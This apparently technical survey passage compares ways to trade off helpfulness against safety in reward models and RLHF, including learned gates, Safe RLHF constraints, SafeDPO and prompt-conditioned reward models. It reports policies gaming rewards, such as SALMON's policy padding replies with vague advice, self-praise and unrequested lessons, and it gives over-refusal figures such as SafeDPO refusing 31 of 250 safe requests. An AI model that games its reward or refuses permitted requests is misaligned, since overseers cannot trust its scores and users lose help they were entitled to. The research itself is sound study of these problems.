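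The second step dealt with verbosity. Most of the outputs tended to rise with it, so any sum with non-negative weights would have favoured wordy replies. The team subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each output:

adjusted score = score − λ · verbosity.

For each output, they chose the λ that brought its rank correlation with verbosity to zero on a reference dataset.

Finally, they trained a small network, the gate, to set the weights. It takes the main network's internal state at the end of the request, before the reply begins, and outputs 19 non-negative weights that sum to one. The reward is the weighted sum of the adjusted scores. They trained the gate on about a million preference pairs, using the usual Bradley-Terry loss and keeping everything else frozen.

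On RewardBench, which tests how often a reward model prefers the better of two replies, ArmoRM scored 89.0. The Bradley-Terry model it started from scored 83.6, and NVIDIA's model, with more than 40 times as many parameters, scored 89.3. Accuracy rose from 65.1% to 76.8% on difficult chat, from 86.4% to 97.3% on reasoning and from 87.8% to 92.2% on safety, but fell from 99.4% to 96.9% on ordinary chat. The team didn't report results for a version with fixed weights, so these results don't separate the effect of the gate from that of the ratings or the extra preference pairs.

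### Weights that depend on the request

In the running example, a gate can give any of the three replies the highest overall score without changing any head's score. The weights below are for helpfulness and safety, in that order.

| Weights | Full answer | Partial answer | Refusal | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.2) | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.26 | Full answer |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.50 | Partial answer |
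| (0.2, 0.8) | 0.26 | 0.68 | 0.74 | Refusal |

The partial answer scores highest when the helpfulness weight is between about 0.29 and 0.67. A good gate might assign a weight in that range to the question about cleaning products, a higher one to a question about algebra, and a lower one to a request for help poisoning someone.

But a gate like ArmoRM's takes only the request as input. If a worried parent and someone planning harm type the same words, they get the same weights. For any one request, the reward is also still a weighted sum, which can never rank some compromises first.

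Even with a gate, someone has to decide how much safety is worth. Annotators do this through the preference pairs used to train the gate, although nobody asks them for a weight. Suppose that many annotators compare the full and partial answers, and that the heads' scores are correct. With a helpfulness weight of w, the partial answer leads by 0.6 − 0.9w. ArmoRM's loss multiplies such gaps by a learned factor, which might be 10. The loss is then smallest at w = 0.51 if 80% of annotators prefer the partial answer, and at w = 0.82 if 80% prefer the full answer.

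ArmoRM therefore also has the problem of hidden context, because its gate was trained partly on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, without labels showing which criterion applied to each pair.

### Learned gates and fixed weights

Later developers adopted the gate. *URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B*, for example, predicts a distribution of scores for each attribute and combines them with a gate inspired by ArmoRM's. There is less evidence that a gate works better than well-chosen fixed weights.

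*ENCORE* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model with ten heads, each for one safety rule, such as preventing discrimination. It then used RewardBench's safety pairs to compare ways of weighting the heads.

| Weighting | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| One randomly chosen head | 76.4 |
| Random weights | 84.2 |
| Equal weights | 85.5 |
| Learned gate | 86.0 |
| Fixed weights based on entropy | 88.5 |

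The winning method gives less weight to rules whose ratings are spread more evenly over the scale, because such rules agreed less often with human preferences. Each weight is proportional to e^(−H/2), where H is the entropy of the rule's ratings, a measure of that spread. Across the ten rules, the correlation between entropy and agreement with human preferences was −0.84 on one dataset and −0.96 on another.

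Most of the method's lead over the gate came from one category, requests that an assistant should not answer, where the method scored 91.9% and the gate 77.2%. The gate did slightly better on harmless requests that should be answered. Since all ten heads measured some aspect of safety, the comparison did not test how well the gate balances safety against helpfulness, which is where request-dependent weights should matter most.

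### Asking GPT-4o for the weights

Developers can also label the weights directly. Wen, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Pragma-VL* for models that answer questions about images. To build their dataset, PragmaSafe, they collected replies from six models and had GPT-4o grade each one for helpfulness and harmlessness from −2 to 2. GPT-4o also picked one of five pairs of weights, such as (1.0, 0.0) where helpfulness was the main concern or (0.5, 0.5) for a neutral question.

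GPT-4o made every judgement five times, and the team took the majority vote for the grades. Taking the majority vote for the weights produced a lopsided distribution, so the team moved each weight by a random amount towards the criterion on which GPT-4o's grades agreed more. This step conflates certainty with importance. For example, GPT-4o may be sure that a reply about gardening is harmless, but its certainty doesn't justify giving harmlessness more weight.

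The reward model has three outputs: helpfulness, harmlessness and a weighted total. The team trained them together and compared the result with two alternatives, using pairs of replies whose labelled scores differed by at least 2. The jointly trained model's total was higher for the reply favoured by GPT-4o's grades and weights in 96.3% of pairs. The figure was 85.5% for a version that learned the two separate scores first, froze them and then learned to combine them, and 79.1% for a version with only one output. The frozen version was probably at a disadvantage because its combining layer received only the two scores, without the question. Since GPT-4o's grades and weights determined which reply counted as correct, the test measures how well the reward model copies GPT-4o's tradeoffs. Unlike ArmoRM, the model doesn't output its weights, so a developer would have to infer them from the three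 scores.

Policies trained on this reward improved. On a test of image-based jailbreaks, reinforcement learning alone cut the success rate of attacks on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 48.8% to 38.8%. Adding earlier training on visual risks cut it to 31.7%. On another benchmark, the fully trained model's replies beat the original model's in 62.7% of comparisons on helpfulness and 67.9% on harmlessness, excluding ties. GPT-4o both labelled the training data and judged these tests. The team didn't train a policy on the same scores with fixed weights, so how much the question-dependent weights contributed is unknown.

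### Joint training and reward hacking

Ratings on several attributes are scarcer than preference pairs, and heads trained on ratings alone often rank replies poorly. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) therefore combined both kinds of data in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*. They put a Bradley-Terry head and several attribute heads on one network and trained the network and heads together on the sum of the preference and rating losses. This training changes the shared network, unlike ArmoRM's regression. The pairs and the ratings can cover different replies.

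The team tested whether joint training reduces reward hacking, the kind of over-optimisation that Bai and colleagues saw. Like Bai's group, they checked the policy's replies against a second reward model, which they called "gold". The policy had 2 billion parameters. In the harder tests, its requests came from a different source than the reward model's training data. The team tried both reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, which generates up to 405 replies and keeps the highest-scoring one.

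The fairest comparison was with the averaged scores of a separate Bradley-Terry model and attribute model, because this pair was also trained on both kinds of data. The pair's gold score rose steadily during reinforcement learning, but under best-of-n sampling the pair did worse than the Bradley-Terry model alone because the attribute model was weak. The jointly trained model beat the pair in both tests.

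Using only the jointly trained model's Bradley-Terry head worked about as well as averaging all its heads. The benefit seems to come from training the shared network on the ratings, so developers may not need the attribute scores after training. With a 7-billion-parameter reward model, even plain Bradley-Terry training led to no clear hacking on unfamiliar requests, so joint training may do the most to prevent hacking when the reward model is small. The gold scores come from another reward model, not from people.

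Joint training also improved accuracy. In a 7-billion-parameter model, adding 40,000 preference pairs raised the attribute heads' RewardBench average from 66.0% to 79.9%, though some of that gain may reflect the extra data. An 8-billion-parameter version with a gate matched ArmoRM's average of 90.4% on the four main categories with about 100,000 training examples, compared with ArmoRM's 1.6 million.

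It is less clear that any of this carries over to objectives that conflict. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions,

average attribute score ≥ c · (Bradley-Terry score) − ε,

where c and ε are constants. A reply that scores well on the Bradley-Terry head should therefore be at least decent on the attributes overall. But c depends on how much the attributes, added together, improve from the rejected reply to the chosen one. In the running example, if annotators always choose the more helpful reply, helpfulness rises by a total of 1.6 over the three pairs and safety falls by 1.6. That makes c zero, and a high Bradley-Terry score then guarantees nothing about the average of the two. The attributes in the experiments, such as helpfulness, coherence and verbosity, conflict much less sharply.

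### Can developers read the tradeoff from the labels?

Labelled heads are meant to make a reward easier to inspect. Wang and colleagues imagine a developer who finds that 60% of a reply's score comes from its length, and corrects the weights. ArmoRM's reward is exactly the sum of 19 weighted scores, so a developer can calculate how much each one contributes. Whether this breakdown is informative depends on what each output measures.

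The labels are somewhat imprecise even in the formula. After the verbosity correction, for instance, the "helpfulness" term is helpfulness minus a multiple of verbosity. Weights also become misleading when heads give similar scores. Suppose the running example had a third head, for honesty, that gave every reply the same score as the safety head. Splitting the weight equally between helpfulness and honesty would produce the same rewards as splitting it equally between helpfulness and safety, but a developer reading the weights would conclude that safety had no effect on the reward. Some overlap is likely in ArmoRM because all 19 outputs are computed from the same frozen network, which was originally trained to give a single overall score.

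ArmoRM's RewardBench results test only the combined reward, so they can't show whether each output measures the quality it is labeled with. Checking the safety output would require pairs of replies that differ in safety but are otherwise about equally good, which ordinary preference data rarely provides. If the safety output often disagreed with annotators in ordinary data, they might have cared more about something else, and if it agreed, it might be tracking general quality.

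A more basic requirement is that the network can distinguish the attributes. *Probing Preference Representations* (Wang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) introduced the MRMBench benchmark to test this. The benchmark trains a simple classifier on each frozen reward model's internal state to predict, for example, whether a reply was harmful. It covers harmlessness and the five attributes in NVIDIA's model. On the harder version, which has three classes per attribute, the multi-head model QRM averaged 64.5%, compared with 67.0% for GPM, another reward model of the same size, and 62.0% for a baseline that the team trained. These models differ in their training data, but having labelled heads evidently didn't give QRM a large advantage. No model ranked near the top on every attribute.

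Some of MRMBench's scores are of little use for comparing reward models. On the easier version of the benchmark, five different models all scored the same 90.9% on complexity, probably because the classifier always guessed the most common label. The harmlessness scores distinguished the models better, ranging from 54.5% to 90.9%.

Even if a classifier can find an attribute in the network, the reward may not depend on it. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) calculated how much each of 64 internal components contributed to the score in ArmoRM and in Skywork-Reward, which gives a single score. For different kinds of test pair, such as safety and correctness, Skywork-Reward's lists of the ten largest contributors shared nine or ten components. ArmoRM's lists shared only six to eight, which might mean that it handles different attributes with different parts of its network.

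Nadaf then replaced each component's activity on the preferred reply with its activity on the rejected one and measured how far the score moved. Components that contributed more did not tend to move the score more when replaced. The average correlation between contribution and replacement effect was −0.26 in Skywork and −0.03 in ArmoRM. This weakens the first result as evidence of specialised mechanisms, although the replacement test used only one pair of replies for each of three attributes. For ArmoRM, he also averaged the 19 heads instead of applying the gate's weights, so the score he studied differs from the one ArmoRM would give a policy in training.

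## Constrained reinforcement learning

With fixed weights or a learned gate, people decide how much helpfulness to give up for more safety, either directly or through labels. In constrained reinforcement learning, developers instead set a limit on average harm. The training algorithm then adjusts the weight on safety while searching for the most helpful policy within that limit. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) adapted the method to language models after it had been used in fields such as robotics and finance.

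### Separate questions for annotators

Annotators for Safe RLHF first marked each reply as safe or unsafe, calling it safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as hate speech, privacy violation and self-harm. They then compared pairs of replies to the same request, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Bai and colleagues had collected these two kinds of label on different conversations, but Safe RLHF collected both for every pair, so its data directly show where the two labels favor different replies.

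To test whether separating the questions helped, the team also collected labels that gave only one overall preference. Annotators agreed with each other on 61.65% of these single labels, compared with 69.00% for helpfulness and 66.53% for safety when the questions were separate. In spot checks, the researchers agreed with fewer than 80% of the single labels and at least 90% of the separate ones. The 90% figure is partly due to the team rejecting batches that fell below it. Separate questions raised annotator agreement by a modest five to seven points, but the single labels also led to a less safe policy. Training on them made the policy clearly more helpful but improved its harmlessness much less than Safe RLHF did.

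### A cost model with a zero point

The reward model for helpfulness is a standard one. The second model is a cost model, which gives higher scores to more harmful replies. A limit on cost, like Llama 2's safety threshold, needs scores that are meaningful on their own, so Dai and colleagues added the safe and unsafe labels to the loss:

loss = −log σ(c(more harmful) − c(less harmful)) − log σ(±c(more harmful)) − log σ(±c(less harmful)).

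The sign is positive for a reply that annotators marked unsafe and negative for one they marked safe. In effect, the two extra terms compare each reply with an imaginary reply on the border between safe and unsafe, which has zero cost by definition.

Suppose an unsafe reply has a cost of 2 and a safe one has a cost of −1. The loss is 0.49. If both costs rise by 3, the first term stays the same, but the safe reply's cost is now positive when it should be negative, and the loss rises to 2.18.

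In the first round of training, the cost model gave 95.6% of test replies a cost with the correct sign. That fell to about 85% in the next two rounds, perhaps because the team had added requests designed to provoke harmful replies. The comparisons mattered as well as the labels, since harmlessness improved much less when the team used the output of a plain safe-or-unsafe classifier as the cost.

### The limit and the multiplier

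The ideal would be to maximise helpfulness while keeping the cost of every possible reply at or below zero. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, so Dai and colleagues relaxed the condition to an average:

maximise average r, subject to average c ≤ limit.

The Lagrangian method turns this into a problem without a constraint. It subtracts the excess cost from the reward, multiplied by a weight μ called the Lagrange multiplier:

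average r − μ · (average c − limit), with μ ≥ 0.

Training then alternates between two updates. The first moves the policy towards replies with a high value of (r − μc) / (1 + μ), with the usual penalty for drift. Dividing by 1 + μ stops a large multiplier from causing large steps. At μ = 1, reward and cost count equally, and at μ = 3 the cost has three quarters of the weight.

The second update changes the multiplier:

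log μ increases by α · μ · (average cost − limit).

The average cost is a moving average over recent replies, and α sets how fast the multiplier μ changes. In the first round α was 0.01, so a multiplier of 1 rises by about 2% in a step where the average cost is 2 above the limit. The multiplier falls when the average cost is below the limit. Updating the logarithm of μ keeps μ positive, but it also makes the step proportional to μ, so a multiplier close to zero recovers slowly.

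The limit was 0 in the first round and −3 in the other two. Under the cost model, a reply with a cost of −3 has about a 5% chance of being more harmful than the borderline reply.

### What three rounds achieved

The team started from Alpaca-7B, a small model that gave harmful and harmless replies in roughly equal numbers. In each round, they collected new labels, trained new reward and cost models, and did more reinforcement learning. From the second round, they also attacked the latest policy and added the successful attacks to the training prompts.

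Annotators flagged 53.08% of the original model's replies to the evaluation requests as harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. In human comparisons, the final model's Elo rating, a score computed from wins and losses, was 364 points higher than the original's for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness, which corresponds to winning about 89% and 80% of comparisons between the two. The drop in harmful replies is evidence for the whole procedure, including the new requests and the stricter limit, not for the constraint alone.

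A separate experiment better isolated the effect of the constraint. The team trained policies on r − v · c with the weight v fixed at 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 100, and GPT-4 compared their replies with the original model's. The two lowest weights and the three highest improved one objective at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but Safe RLHF still beat them on the two objectives combined.

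### The running example under a limit

For the question about cleaning products, the cost can be defined as 0.5 − s, where s is the safety score, so that a score of 0.5 gives a cost of 0. The full answer has a cost of 0.4, the partial answer −0.2 and the refusal −0.4. If the average cost may be at most 0, the most helpful policy gives the full answer one time in three and the partial answer otherwise. Its average cost is (0.4 − 0.2 − 0.2) / 3 = 0, and its average helpfulness is 0.7.

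The multiplier μ is 0.5 because at that value the full and partial answers tie at r − μc = 0.7, while the refusal has 0.3. Economists call such a multiplier a shadow price. Here it is the helpfulness gained for each unit of extra cost allowed.

| Limit on average cost | Full answer | Partial answer | Refusal | Average helpfulness | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.90 | 0 to 0.5 |
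| 0.1 | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 33% | 67% | 0% | 0.70 | 0.5 |
| −0.2 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.60 | 0.5 to 2.5 |
| −0.3 | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0.35 | 2.5 |

A policy can therefore meet a limit of 0 and still give dangerous answers to a third of the people who ask, because its safe partial answers offset the unsafe full ones.

Safe replies to unrelated requests can also offset unsafe ones. Suppose that half of all requests are algebra questions, whose answers are safe and have a cost of −0.5. The policy can then give the full answer every time someone asks about cleaning products, because the overall average cost is (0.4 − 0.5) / 2 = −0.05. The same limit is therefore stricter or looser depending on the mix of training requests, which Dai and colleagues changed every round.

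### Are constraints better than weights?

The experiment with seven weights suggests that an adjustable weight beats a fixed one, but in theory the right fixed weight should do equally well. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proved that limits and weights lead to the same set of best tradeoffs.

The argument is simple when each request gets one reply. If a fair or biased coin decides which of two policies answers, the average cost and helpfulness lie on the straight line between those of the two policies. The achievable averages therefore form a convex set, a shape with no dents. Through any point on the edge of this shape, one can draw a straight line that doesn't cut into it. The slope of that line is an exchange rate between helpfulness and cost, and at that rate no policy has a higher weighted sum than the policy at that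 point.

Paternain and colleagues extended this to long sequences of actions, where mixing two policies takes more care. They assumed rewards are bounded and at least one policy stays strictly within the limit. For neural network policies, the result holds approximately, and the error shrinks as the network becomes more flexible.

In the running example, the constrained optimum lies on the line from the full answer to the partial answer. The line's slope, 0.5, is also the weight at which the two answers tied under a weighted sum. With a limit on the average, as with a weighted sum, a compromise that is worse than a mixture of the extremes is never optimal. If the partial answer had h = 0.5 and s = 0.45, the best policy under a limit of 0 would give the full answer half the time and refuse the other half.

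Ties cause a practical problem. Without a drift penalty, the best policy always gives the full answer when μ is slightly below 0.5 and always gives the partial answer when μ is slightly above. During training, the policy could swing between the two and meet the limit only on average over time. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) makes this objection and notes that developers can't fix the problem by averaging a large model's parameters. It proposes a fixed penalty that applies only while the average cost exceeds the limit. In the running example, any such penalty with a weight above 0.5 makes the one-in-three policy the only best policy.

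A drift penalty also removes the tie. With the penalty of 0.1 and the even starting policy used earlier, the optimal policy meets the limit of 0 at μ = 0.61. It then gives the full answer 34% of the time, the partial answer 65% and the refusal 1%. A developer who fixed the weight at 0.61 would get the same policy, but would have no way to guess that number beforehand.

Safe RLHF may have beaten all seven fixed weights because the best fixed weight lay between the ones tested, which were widely spaced. In practice, training also stops before the optimum, so two runs can produce different policies even if their final weights are equal. A sharper test would retrain with the weight fixed at the value where the multiplier settled.

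A constraint has practical advantages over a fixed weight, even if in theory it leads to no better policy. A limit on cost is often easier to state than an exchange rate between reward and cost, provided the cost has a meaningful zero. A limit of 0 also doesn't depend on the cost model's units. If every cost were ten times larger, the multiplier would settle at a tenth of its former value and the policy would be the same, whereas a fixed weight would have to be changed by hand. The multiplier also adjusts as the policy changes. By the third round of Safe RLHF, the policy was already fairly safe, and training mostly improved its helpfulness while keeping harm low.

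### Limits on each reply

In *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) called the problem with averages "safety compensation". In their simplest example, one reply has a safety cost of −10 and another has a safety cost of 5. The average is −2.5, so the policy passes even though the second reply is unsafe.

Their remedy, RePO, replaces each cost c with max(c, 0), so a very safe reply cannot offset an unsafe one. In the running example, the full answer's score is 0.9 − 0.4μ and the partial answer's stays at 0.6. The multiplier μ can no longer fall, because the average of these costs is never negative. Once μ exceeds 0.75, the partial answer always scores higher.

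Peng and colleagues tested this on a model whose average cost already met the limit, although nearly half of its replies were unsafe. More training with the limit on average cost did not make the model safer, but training with RePO reduced the number of unsafe replies.

*SafeDPO*, by Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), returns to the ideal that Dai and colleagues had relaxed, in which unsafe replies have zero probability. It builds on Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. DPO raises the probability of the chosen reply relative to the rejected one, measuring both against the starting policy. Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024) had already combined DPO with a safety constraint in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, and reported higher rewards than a Safe RLHF approach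 under the same constraint.

Kim and colleagues set the reward of every unsafe reply to minus infinity. They then showed that developers can get the same effect by editing the helpfulness pairs:

- If the preferred reply is safe, the pair stays as it is.
- If the preferred reply is unsafe and the other is safe, the two swap places.
- If both are unsafe, the pair is dropped.

In the running example, only the full answer is unsafe, so it now loses both comparisons it had won. The partial answer still beats the refusal, so the new order is partial answer, refusal, full answer.

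The method has one extra setting, a margin that widens the gap between safe and unsafe replies. *BSO* (2026) calls it a heuristic that does not follow from the objective. Kim and colleagues proved that the margin leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but setting it to 50 made their trained model less helpful.

Kim and colleagues also tested for excessive caution using XSTest, which contains 200 unsafe requests and 250 safe ones. Some of the safe requests sound dangerous, such as a question about killing someone in a video game. GPT-5.1 judged the replies.

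| Training method | Safe requests refused, fully or partly (%) | Harmless replies to unsafe requests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on helpfulness labels | 0 | 14.5 |
| The same, without pairs whose preferred reply is unsafe | 0.4 | 26.5 |
| Safe RLHF | 3.2 | 84.5 |
| SafeDPO | 12.4 | 100 |

Removing the bad examples did little, so the policy evidently has to learn from pairs in which an unsafe reply is rejected. SafeDPO eliminated the harmful replies, but it refused 31 of the 250 safe requests, compared with 8 for Safe RLHF. This is roughly what one would expect from a rule that lets no amount of helpfulness make up for an unsafe reply.

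SafeDPO and Safe RLHF scored almost the same on ordinary test questions. Five human annotators gave SafeDPO 0.943 for safety and 0.499 for helpfulness, and Safe RLHF 0.932 and 0.497. The starting model for both scored 0.43 for safety and 0.868 for helpfulness. SafeDPO's main advantage on these questions is therefore its simplicity, since it needs no reward model, cost model or sampling during training.

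### A limit with a guarantee

Safe RLHF can also miss its own limit. Training estimates the average cost from a finite sample of replies, and a policy can look safe by luck. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, addressed this with a method called HC-RLHF. They set aside some of the requests before training. During training, the constraint applies to the average cost plus a multiple of its standard deviation, which makes it deliberately pessimistic. The finished policy then answers the requests that were set aside, and the method computes an upper confidence bound on its average cost:

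bound = average cost + t · (standard deviation) / √m.

Here m is the number of replies and t comes from Student's t-distribution. If the bound is above the limit, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" instead of a policy. Developers choose the probability of wrongly passing a policy, for example 10%.

The safety test changes little in the running example. The one-in-three policy has costs with a standard deviation of 0.28. With 1,000 replies and a 10% error rate, passing requires a measured average cost of about −0.011 or lower, which corresponds to giving the full answer 31% of the time instead of 33%. The test makes it more certain that the average cost is within the limit, but its guarantee doesn't cover individual replies.

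In 30 trials at a 10% error rate, HC-RLHF never returned a policy that broke the limit, which is good evidence that the true failure rate is below 10%. Chittepu and colleagues also tested five limits, with one run for each. Safe RLHF met limits of 0, −4 and −7 but missed −9 and −12, while HC-RLHF met all five. On 100 test requests, GPT-4 preferred HC-RLHF's reply for helpfulness in 55% of cases and Safe RLHF's in 30%. For harmlessness, it preferred HC-RLHF's reply in 46% of cases and Safe RLHF's in 29%.

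The guarantee applies to the learned cost, and only while users send the same kinds of request as in training. Chittepu and colleagues trained the cost model on comparisons alone, without the terms that Safe RLHF uses to anchor the zero point. An average cost below 0 therefore doesn't by itself mean that replies are mostly safe.

### A limit on the worst replies

An average also doesn't distinguish one catastrophic reply from many slightly bad ones. If the *worst third* of replies in the running example had to average a cost of at most 0, the policy could give the full answer only one time in nine, and average helpfulness would fall from 0.70 to 0.63.

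*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a family of cost limits called RAD. The method sorts the costs of the trained policy's replies from lowest to highest, does the same for the starting policy, and compares the two lists rank by rank. The constraint requires the weighted sum of the reductions in cost across ranks to reach a set amount, and developers choose the weights. Equal weights approximate a limit on the average cost, and weights concentrated on the highest-cost ranks target the worst replies. Because RAD compares two policies scored by the same cost model, adding a constant to every score does not change the constraint.

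The sum counts only the ranks at which cost fell, so a policy could satisfy the constraint while becoming more harmful at other ranks. However, Chittepu and colleagues report that these increases in harm usually shrink towards zero during training.

The experiments compared seven weightings with Safe RLHF on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, with three runs for each. By the cost model's own scores, 93% of Safe RLHF's replies were safe. Five of the seven weightings did better, and the best, which counted only the most harmful replies, reached 97%. The other two reached 92% and 88%. The 97% version was less helpful than Safe RLHF, but three others reached 96% and were about as helpful as Safe RLHF.

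The gains were less clear on HarmBench, a set of adversarial requests that neither method used in training. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the version that counted only the most harmful replies won 28.6% of comparisons with Safe RLHF and lost 24.9%. The version with equal weights won 38.0% and lost 39.8%. Most of these differences are smaller than the variation between runs, so the benefit of targeting the worst replies is plausible but small in the data.

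### Setting the tradeoff at generation time

All of these methods train the limit into the policy, so changing the limit requires retraining. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) proposed LARA, which leaves the policy's weights unchanged. The policy writes several replies to each request, and the system returns the one with the highest r − μc.

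The method sets the multiplier μ using a small set of calibration requests. The policy writes several replies to each, and the method weights every reply by e^((r − μc)/β), where β is the strength of an assumed drift penalty. The weighted average cost never increases as μ rises, so a binary search can find the value at which the cost meets the limit (μ = 0.61 in the running example). A new limit requires only a new search, but the system has to write and score several replies for every question.

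For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the search selected a multiplier of 0.6. Smaller values broke the limit, and larger ones reduced helpfulness unnecessarily. When scored with reward and cost models from the Safe RLHF project, LARA's replies were more helpful than SafeDPO's and about as harmless. Safe RLHF still had the best tradeoff of the methods tested.

GPT-4o-mini's ratings stayed about the same whether the multiplier μ was 0, 0.6 or 2. Chittepu and colleagues found that its helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the reward and cost models, and concluded that it was mostly rating overall quality. That explanation is reasonable, but the result could also mean that the multiplier changes the learned scores more than it changes the replies. If GPT-4 also rates mostly overall quality, it was a poor judge for Dai and colleagues' comparison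 of Safe RLHF with fixed weights.

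## One reward model that reads its criteria from a prompt

A prompt-conditioned reward model takes a request x, a reply y and a condition c, the text that names the criteria. It returns one score, r(x, y, c). Training uses the ordinary loss on preference pairs, with the condition added to the input:

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen, c) − r(x, rejected, c)).

The same two replies can now have opposite labels under two criteria without the labels contradicting each other. In the running example, pooling equal numbers of helpfulness and safety labels left all three replies tied. If every label comes with its criterion, the same data fully determine both rankings.

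### Sparrow's rules and SALMON's principles

An early model of this kind judged Sparrow, a dialogue agent from DeepMind. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) lists 23 short rules for Sparrow, such as not making threats and not offering financial advice. The researchers showed participants one rule at a time, asked them to try to get Sparrow to break it, and then asked whether it had. They used the answers to fine-tune a 70-billion-parameter language model, which read a dialogue and one rule from its prompt and output the probability that the dialogue broke the rule. One network could therefore check all 23 rules, with much of the computation for a dialogue shared across them.

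Only the rules worked this way. Helpfulness had a separate reward model, trained on comparisons. To choose among several candidate replies, Sparrow multiplied the two kinds of score:

total = σ(preference score − average preference score) × (p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ)^(1/n),

where pᵢ is the probability that the reply follows rule i. The root makes this formula lenient towards a single violation. Suppose a reply almost certainly breaks one of 23 rules (p = 0.01) and certainly follows the rest. The second factor is still 0.82, so the reply beats a fully compliant one of average quality if its preference score is more than 0.45 above average.

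Reinforcement learning on the preference score alone made raters like Sparrow's replies much more, but Sparrow also broke more rules. Adding the rule score and adversarial conversations gave the lowest violation rate, and raters still clearly preferred this version to the original prompted model.

*SALMON* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) made the whole learned preference score depend on written principles and used no human comparisons. A language model compared two replies under each principle, and the difference between the log probabilities of its two possible answers measured the strength of its preference. The team also wrote a negative version of every principle. The negative version of "concise", for example, favours a reply that avoids the question. Each training example for the reward model listed a random selection of principles, some of them negated, and its label was the reply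 preferred under the principle with the largest difference.

Negating a principle can reverse the label while the request and the replies stay the same. A reward model that ignores the principles can't fit both versions, so training on both favors a model that uses them.

The largest-difference rule also settles conflicts between principles in the same condition. Suppose the condition asks for both helpfulness and safety, with the same differences as in the running example. The partial answer scores 0.3 lower than the full answer on helpfulness but 0.6 higher on safety, so the rule prefers it. The rule also prefers it to the refusal, because it scores 0.5 higher on helpfulness and only 0.2 lower on safety. With two principles, this rule always ranks replies in the same order as h + s. With more than two it may not, because each comparison uses only the principle with the largest difference.

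During reinforcement learning, Sun and colleagues drew three principles at random for each request, favoring the ethical principle when the request was meant to provoke a harmful reply. In early experiments, the policy raised its score without improving by giving vague advice, praising itself, and adding lessons nobody had asked for. The team wrote one new principle against each habit and kept the same reward model, whereas Meta had collected new human comparisons every week.

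The resulting assistant, Dromedary-2, scored 7.4 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, compared with 6.9 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. Both came from the same base model, but their supervised training also differed, so the reward model doesn't account for the whole gap.

### InternLM2, step by step

The *InternLM2 Technical Report* (Cai, Cao and colleagues, 2024) describes a single "conditional reward model" used to train InternLM2, a family of open models with up to 20 billion parameters from Shanghai AI Laboratory and its partners. The developers chose a single reward model because they thought that using several, as in Llama 2, added too much computation and slowed training.

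They gathered up to 2.4 million preference pairs on dialogue, articles, poetry, summaries, code, mathematics and formatted output. They gave different kinds of data different system prompts, which are placed before the conversation and specify which preferences the reward model should apply. The reward model started from a chat model that already followed instructions, and the team expected it to follow these prompts too.

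They changed the loss so that easy pairs would count for less:

loss = −(1 − 2 · max(0, P − 0.5))² · log P, with P = σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

This is a focal ranking loss. When the reward model ranks a pair wrongly, P is below 0.5, so the bracket equals 1 and the loss is the usual ranking loss. When the chosen reply scores 2 points higher than the rejected one, the bracket reduces the loss from 0.13 to 0.007, so the pair has almost no effect on training.

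The change also affects what a score gap means. Under the ordinary loss, an 80–20 split among annotators leads to a gap of 1.39. Under the focal version, the best gap is about 1.06, because the loss gives the majority's labels less weight once the reward model ranks the responses the same way. The scores therefore understate the size of the majority, though the majority's choice still ranks first.

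A second term, multiplied by 0.02, keeps scores between −5 and 5:

penalty = −log(r + 5) − log(5 − r).

The term grows without limit as a score approaches either end of its range and is lowest at zero. It stops Bradley-Terry scores from all drifting up or down together. The developers wanted a stable range so they wouldn't have to adjust the reinforcement learning settings for each new reward model. Unlike the zero in Safe RLHF's cost model, the zero here doesn't separate acceptable replies from unacceptable ones.

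Reinforcement learning used four models of equal size: the policy, a frozen copy of it used to compute the drift penalty, the reward model, and a critic, which predicts the reward the policy will earn. To score each reply, the system looked up the prompt for the request's domain and put it before the conversation in the reward model's input. The other three models did not receive this prompt.

InternLM2's developers repeated the procedure for three rounds. When they found a new kind of reward hacking, they added 20 to 100 preference pairs that showed the problem, which was enough to largely stop it. They corrected the reward model with data even though it could read instructions, whereas SALMON's developers wrote new instructions.

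### Separate models with a router

If the domain of the request fixes the condition, the condition is a function of the request, c(x), and the reward is r(x, y, c(x)). This depends only on the request and the reply. With three domains and three prompts, a developer could define

r₁(x, y) = r(x, y, c₁), r₂(x, y) = r(x, y, c₂), r₃(x, y) = r(x, y, c₃),

and send each request to one of them. Formally, InternLM2's design is therefore a set of separate reward models with a router. The reverse also holds, since any such set can be written as one function with a condition. Reading the criteria from a prompt doesn't let developers express any reward that separate models couldn't.

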